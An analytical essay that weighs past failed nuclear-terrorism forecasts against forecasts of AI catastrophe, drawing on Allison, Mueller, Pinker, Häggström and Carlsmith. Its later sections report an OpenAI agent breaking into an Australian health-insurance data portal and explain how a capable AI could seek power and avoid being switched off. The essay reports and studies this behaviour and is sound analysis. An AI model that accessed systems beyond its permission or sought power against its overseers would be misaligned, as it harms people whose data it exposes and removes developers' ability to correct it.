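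Ukraine is Allison's best example of prevention. In 2010 it had enough nuclear material for 15 bombs at sites including Sevastopol and Kharkov, and by 2012 all of it was gone. Two years later Russia seized Crimea, and armed groups took over government buildings in the east. Allison argued that if the material had still been there, such groups could have had the means to make bombs or could have sold it. Removing it was worthwhile, but terrorists might not have got it even if it had stayed, because Sevastopol fell to the Russian state and Kharkov remained under Ukrainian control.

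The number of states holding material is also a rough measure of risk, because a country with one research reactor counts as much as Russia. Russia and Pakistan, the sources that worried Allison most in 2004, both kept their stocks.

Allison's forecast assumed that governments would carry on as they were in 2004, so only later efforts can excuse its failure. That excludes some of the most impressive achievements, which came before he put the odds at 51%. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, as many as 250 could go astray. American money helped bring the weapons back to Russia, and 25 years later nobody had found a loose one. In 1994 the United States removed more than half a ton of highly enriched uranium from a poorly guarded warehouse in Kazakhstan. Al-Qaeda lost its Afghan camps after the invasion of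 2001.

Allison's own assessment in 2018 makes it even harder to credit prevention. He judged that failures and new dangers had matched the successes, and wrote that the United States had been "running faster" but "falling further behind". North Korea had tested six nuclear weapons, Pakistan was developing small ones for use near the Indian border, and Russia had stopped cooperating with the United States on nuclear security. If the gains and losses canceled out, prevention cannot explain why his first forecast failed. Allison could reply that the risk dipped for a while because most of the gains came before 2014 and several of the losses came later. That is possible, but North Korea's first test was in 2006, and he never gave a lower estimate of the risk for those years.

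Allison could not make the same reply about the second decade. When he gave odds of 51% or more in 2018, he already knew about the summits, the reactors, Ukraine and al-Qaeda. He asked the Trump administration to revive cooperation with Russia, preserve the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program and continue the summits. The United States abandoned the agreement, and the 2016 summit was the last. An 89-member group that the United States and Russia had founded to combat nuclear terrorism paused its work after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its replacement has 63 members and does not include Russia, China or India, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026). There was still no attack even though governments ignored much of his advice, so the second quiet decade is better evidence against his estimate than the first.

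### Kennedy's warning

Allison's model for a warning that prevents what it predicts is President Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy said that by the 1970s a president might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them. Allison argued in 2009 that this fear set off the diplomacy that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which 184 countries have renounced the bomb, including 40 with the technical ability to build one. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

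According to a Belfer Center transcript, Allison said at a panel in Munich in February 2026 that no analyst in 1963 had called Kennedy's forecast crazy. He thought someone betting then that there would be only nine nuclear states in 2026 could have got odds of 10,000 to 1. Those odds show how surprised the experts of 1963 would be, but they would be just as surprised if they had overestimated how many countries wanted a bomb.

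Mueller argued in *Atomic Obsession* that few states wanted nuclear weapons in the first place, because they cost a great deal and have little use, and he treated Kennedy's forecast as typical of "generations of alarmists". Allison finds restraint much harder to explain. In an interview with Mecklin (2025), *Harvard’s Graham Allison on the second Trump administration*, he pointed out that many countries once had serious weapons programs and that a campaign persuaded them to stop. Yet he also said that a nuclear-armed Canada "seems crazy", although Canada has long had reactors. He would probably answer that Canada can do without nuclear weapons because the United States has promised to defend it, and that such promises are part of the policy that worked.

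Both explanations seem partly right. Historians can study how much each contributed because they can identify the governments that started weapons programs and examine why they gave them up. There is no comparable list of terrorist groups that came close to getting a nuclear bomb and then stopped. Kennedy's case shows that a warning can help prevent what it predicts, but we would need separate evidence that Allison's did.

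### Telling prevention from exaggeration

The most direct evidence for prevention would be signs that security measures stopped serious attempts or deterred them, such as thieves working for terrorists who were caught at a nuclear site, or captured documents in which a group gave up on a theft because the guards were too good. HSToday counts roughly two dozen seizures of weapons-usable material since the 1990s, but the known cases do not include a group close to having a bomb. It also reports that al-Qaeda and others "made little progress" and suggests that terrorists probably concluded that a bomb was beyond their abilities, which sounds more like Mueller's explanation than HSToday's own. The National Academies cite a count of more than 80 attacks on nuclear facilities since 1963, yet Bunn knew of no confirmed terrorist attack that was clearly meant to steal material. Global Security Review's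 *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism in the Era of Great Power Competition* raises the possibility that no group ever really tried. Secret files, such as the classified annex to the National Academies' report, could change this picture.

Dirty bombs can be made with radioactive material used in hospitals and industry, which is much easier to get than highly enriched uranium. In 2018 Allison considered a terrorist dirty bomb a matter of "when, not if". If the locks on fissile material were the main obstacle to nuclear terrorism, we might expect terrorists to have used a dirty bomb by now. That none has done so suggests that few groups want such weapons or can organize an attack with them. It is weaker evidence against the view that the campaign to break up al-Qaeda prevented a nuclear attack, since killing a group's planners prevents both kinds of attack.

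We can also compare periods of strong and weak security. Russian controls were at their worst in the 1990s, when Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and al-Qaeda had a safe base, yet neither got a bomb. This favors Mueller, but only modestly, because so few groups were interested. Security may now be weakening again. The National Academies found that attention was waning and important guardrails were becoming less effective. Insiders have had a part in nearly all documented thefts and sabotage, yet the Nuclear Threat Initiative found that only 26 of 50 countries and areas with fissile material or nuclear facilities require employees to report suspicious behavior. If prevention kept terrorists from getting a bomb, serious attempts should become more common as it weakens. If they remain as rare as in the 1990s, the threat was probably never as large as Allison thought.

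## Pinker's use of the record against AI forecasts, and how far it carries over

Steven Pinker treats failed nuclear predictions as examples of a general human weakness for prophecies of doom. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2018) concedes that nobody can refute a forecaster who gave only a probability. But Mueller had collected more than seventy false predictions, with deadlines spread over several decades, and Pinker thought so many misses suggested that forecasters were "biased toward scaring people". The connection to Allison is loose, since Pinker's sentence names Mueller but not Allison. The sentence is also not about AI. The book's next chapter, *The Future of Progress*, includes in a list of good news that nuclear terrorism has never happened, "in defiance of forty years of expert predictions".

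We can't tell how often predictions fail from a collection of false ones alone. We would also need to know how many warnings came true, and how many experts gave low estimates that nobody collected. The spread of deadlines does help Pinker's argument, because misses in separate periods count as separate tests.

Pinker has not always described the danger as Mueller does. In an essay in Edge's *What Should We Be Worried About?* (2013), he wrote that thieves had an opening to steal weapons and fissile material after the Soviet Union fell, but that most experts thought it would soon close. He cited Mueller's *Atomic Obsession* for this, though it sounds more like Allison's view that governments reduced the danger than Mueller's view that it was never large.

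### Why Pinker distrusts the numbers

In an adaptation of the book for The Globe and Mail, Pinker argues that we cannot replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a probability for a very unlikely disaster is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". He thinks these estimates tend to be too high, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it and give bad news extra weight. Commentators also gain by predicting disaster, since it makes them look serious rather than naive.

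This describes Allison's 51% well, since he had no model behind it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes the same complaint about made-up probabilities of AI catastrophe. His example is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

But low probability estimates are judgments too. Pinker applies his argument to "highly improbable events", and no record of repeated trials shows that they are improbable. Torres, a writer on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future), makes this objection in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Torres cites an informal survey of experts by an Oxford institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction before 2100 was 19%. As with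 Lugar's respondents, people who study extinction are likely to be those who already worry about it, so the survey is poor evidence that the chance is 19%. It does show that Pinker needs an argument for calling these events "highly improbable".

### The Y2K bug

Pinker's main example of a technological false alarm is the Y2K bug. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on January 1, 2000, many programs would read the year as 1900. Experts warned of plane crashes and reactor meltdowns, and the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Almost nothing went wrong. Pinker compares the programmers who took credit for this to a man selling elephant repellent, because many countries and small businesses that had not prepared had no problems either.

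Torres replies that Pinker was selective in his use of a short New York Times article and its accompanying video, which concluded that much of the alarm about Y2K was overblown but some concerns were legitimate. The video also reports that a US Senate inquiry credited government and industry with averting a crisis, although they may have overspent by 30%. By the Senate's account, the Y2K forecast was partly self-defeating, because it prompted the work that averted the crisis.

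Pinker has the better evidence on the size of the Y2K threat, because he can compare places that prepared with places that didn't. Nobody can do that for nuclear terrorism. The comparison isn't conclusive, since an unprepared business may have had few computers, or may have bought software that its maker had already fixed. Y2K warnings were also unusually easy to check, because engineers knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and could test a program by changing the computer's clock.

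### Pinker's case against AI doom, and the replies

Pinker calls the fear that AI will annihilate humanity a 21st-century version of the Y2K bug. He divides it into two fears, the first being that AI will want to dominate us. He answers that intelligence and dominance occur together in humans because we evolved, and that a designed intelligence need not want power. The second fear is that an AI will destroy us while pursuing a goal we gave it, like an imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips. He says this would take engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The AI would also have to be a genius that makes elementary mistakes about what people meant.

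In an email published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker added that nobody builds a complex technology to serve one goal regardless of the consequences. He noted that even his food processor has a safety guard, and he called the existential threat from AI "completely hypothetical".

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Pinker argues against a position that serious researchers do not hold. Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, complains that Pinker ignores the theory of AI goals that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed. The theory distinguishes final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it achieve its final goals. Almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach if someone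 switches the system off. A capable AI could therefore seek power without any instinct to dominate. It would not need to misunderstand anyone either, because it could know exactly what people wanted and still pursue whatever goals its training had instilled.

This answers Pinker's points about dominance and stupidity but not his point about engineering, because developers may find and remove such goals before a system can do much harm.

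In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". One of his reasons, quoted in Alexander's reply, is that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. That is a reason to doubt that an AI could know everything, but it would not have to know everything to be dangerous.

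In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) turned in November to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone. He pointed out that 2027, which they had called the most likely year, was about six weeks away. But the passage he quoted puts the killing in mid-2030, so a 2027 without a catastrophe would not test that part of the scenario.

Mueller (2026) also extends his argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, which compares talk of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade with earlier prophecies about war. After the First World War, for example, a British prime minister and others said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. This example is awkward for Mueller because, although European civilization survived, the next war did come and killed tens of millions of people.

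A record of false alarms is a good reason to be skeptical of a new warning before examining it. But once someone has explained how the harm would come about, we have to examine the explanation, and a bad forecast about nuclear terrorism doesn't show that an argument about AI is mistaken. Torres similarly objects that Pinker lumps scientists' warnings together with religious prophecies, though the two rest on completely different grounds.

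Torres also points out that nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of extinction, so every past one that we can examine has failed, however large the risk was. This doesn't excuse Allison's forecast, because most people would have survived a bomb in one city and could have seen that he was right.

### Harm without intent

Mueller argued largely that few groups wanted a nuclear bomb and that those that did would struggle to assemble a skilled, loyal team. Neither obstacle makes an AI accident less likely. Companies build AI openly, with large budgets and thousands of skilled employees, and an accident would require only that a system do something its makers didn't intend.

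Another reason for reassurance is that terrorists would be trying to make a nuclear attack succeed, while AI developers have strong reasons to prevent a disaster and can test, repair or withdraw their systems. How reassuring this is depends on whether tests reveal dangerous behavior and whether competition pushes companies to release systems before they finish checking them, and the record of nuclear terrorism is not evidence about either.

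### Scarce uranium and spreading AI

Allison's plan for preventing nuclear terrorism relied on the scarcity of fissile material. AI has a partial equivalent, since training the most capable models takes large data centers full of specialized chips. But a trained model is a set of files that anyone can copy once the developer publishes them or a thief steals them. Nobody can then recover every copy the way the United States recovered the uranium from Kazakhstan.

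The difficulty of the task also changes much faster for AI. A group that wants to build a Hiroshima-type bomb needs about as much uranium now as in 2004, so twenty years without an attack are some evidence about the next twenty. AI systems, however, become more capable every year. If, for illustration, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.01% in the first year and doubled every year, the chance would be 0.3% over the first five years and 9.6% over the next five. The first five years would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe, but that would be little evidence that the next five were safe.

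The same reasoning makes the AI forecasts hard to test. If a forecaster expects most of the danger to come from future systems, the lack of a catastrophe from today's systems is almost no evidence against the forecast.

### Warning signs

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has come close to having a nuclear bomb, but AI systems have already misbehaved many times on a small scale. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one agent that broke into a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system in June. The government did not learn of it until September.

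These incidents weaken Pinker's assurance that engineers will build in the safeguards a system needs. The agents came from a leading company with strong reasons to avoid embarrassment, and they still did things the company did not want.

They are not evidence that a catastrophe is coming, though. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor. We would expect minor failures whether AI is an ordinary technology with ordinary faults or is on the way to something much worse, so they barely help us tell the two apart. The count of 19 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out or how many cases nobody noticed. Stronger evidence would be agents that kept working against their developers after being discovered, or incidents whose damage grew steadily as the models improved.

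### Which way forecasters have erred

Experts on nuclear terrorism overestimated terrorists, whereas AI forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute reported that year that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the subject experts 8.6%.

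Alexander (2026) says in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker made similar mistakes. In 2022 the language model GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that larger versions would keep failing at such problems. In 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. But GPT-4 could do the sum, and by the fall of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

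These are all forecasts of progress, and a forecaster can underestimate progress without underestimating harm. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The Olympiad result is a reason to expect powerful systems sooner than either group did, but it doesn't show whether those systems would kill anyone.

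Far fewer forecasts of harm from AI have been settled, and at least one of them overestimated the danger, as Allison's did. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### AI-assisted biological terrorism

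The AI risk closest to nuclear terrorism is a terrorist group using AI to help it make a biological weapon. This scenario does require someone who wants mass murder, and the group would face the obstacles Mueller described. It would have to recruit capable people, keep them loyal and work unnoticed. Pinker makes much the same argument about biological and cyber attacks in *Enlightenment Now*. He starts with the few people who want to commit mass murder, then narrows them to the fraction who could make an effective weapon, the fraction of those whose plots would succeed, and the fraction of those plots that would end civilization.

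AI could increase the fraction able to make an effective weapon by giving unskilled people expert help. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned the novices to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

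This supports Mueller's view that practical skill is hard to acquire, even with good instructions. But so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Small gains at each step can compound over a whole project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three steps, completing all three would be 2.7 times as likely. At the two ends of the range, that figure would be 0.4 or 18. The trial therefore leaves open whether AI makes such a project much easier. It also tested models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have come out since.

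Locking up materials would help less against biological terrorism than against nuclear terrorism. Unlike stolen uranium, a virus or bacterium multiplies, so a very small sample can be enough. A group's intentions and skills therefore matter more, and Mueller thought terrorists lacked both.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Pinker objects to the form of many arguments for AI catastrophe as well as their content. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that they rely on a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out his assumptions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made public in April 2021, and assigned a probability to each. Like Mueller, he based his estimate on a chain of steps, and his covers the period up to 2070.

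| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically, with advanced abilities | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
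| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith avoids one of Mueller's mistakes, because each of his figures assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. But nobody has measured his probabilities either. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives a total of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Few people could be confident that their judgment on such questions is accurate to within ten points, so Pinker is right to call the result a readout of subjective confidence. The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon.

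The list is still useful because it lets a critic say which step is wrong. It also separates progress in AI from harm caused by AI. After the advances of the past few years, we can reasonably treat the first two steps as nearly certain. Keeping Carlsmith's other figures, that raises the overall probability to just under 10%. Anyone who puts it much higher or lower has to argue about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, and whether people would stop the ones that do.
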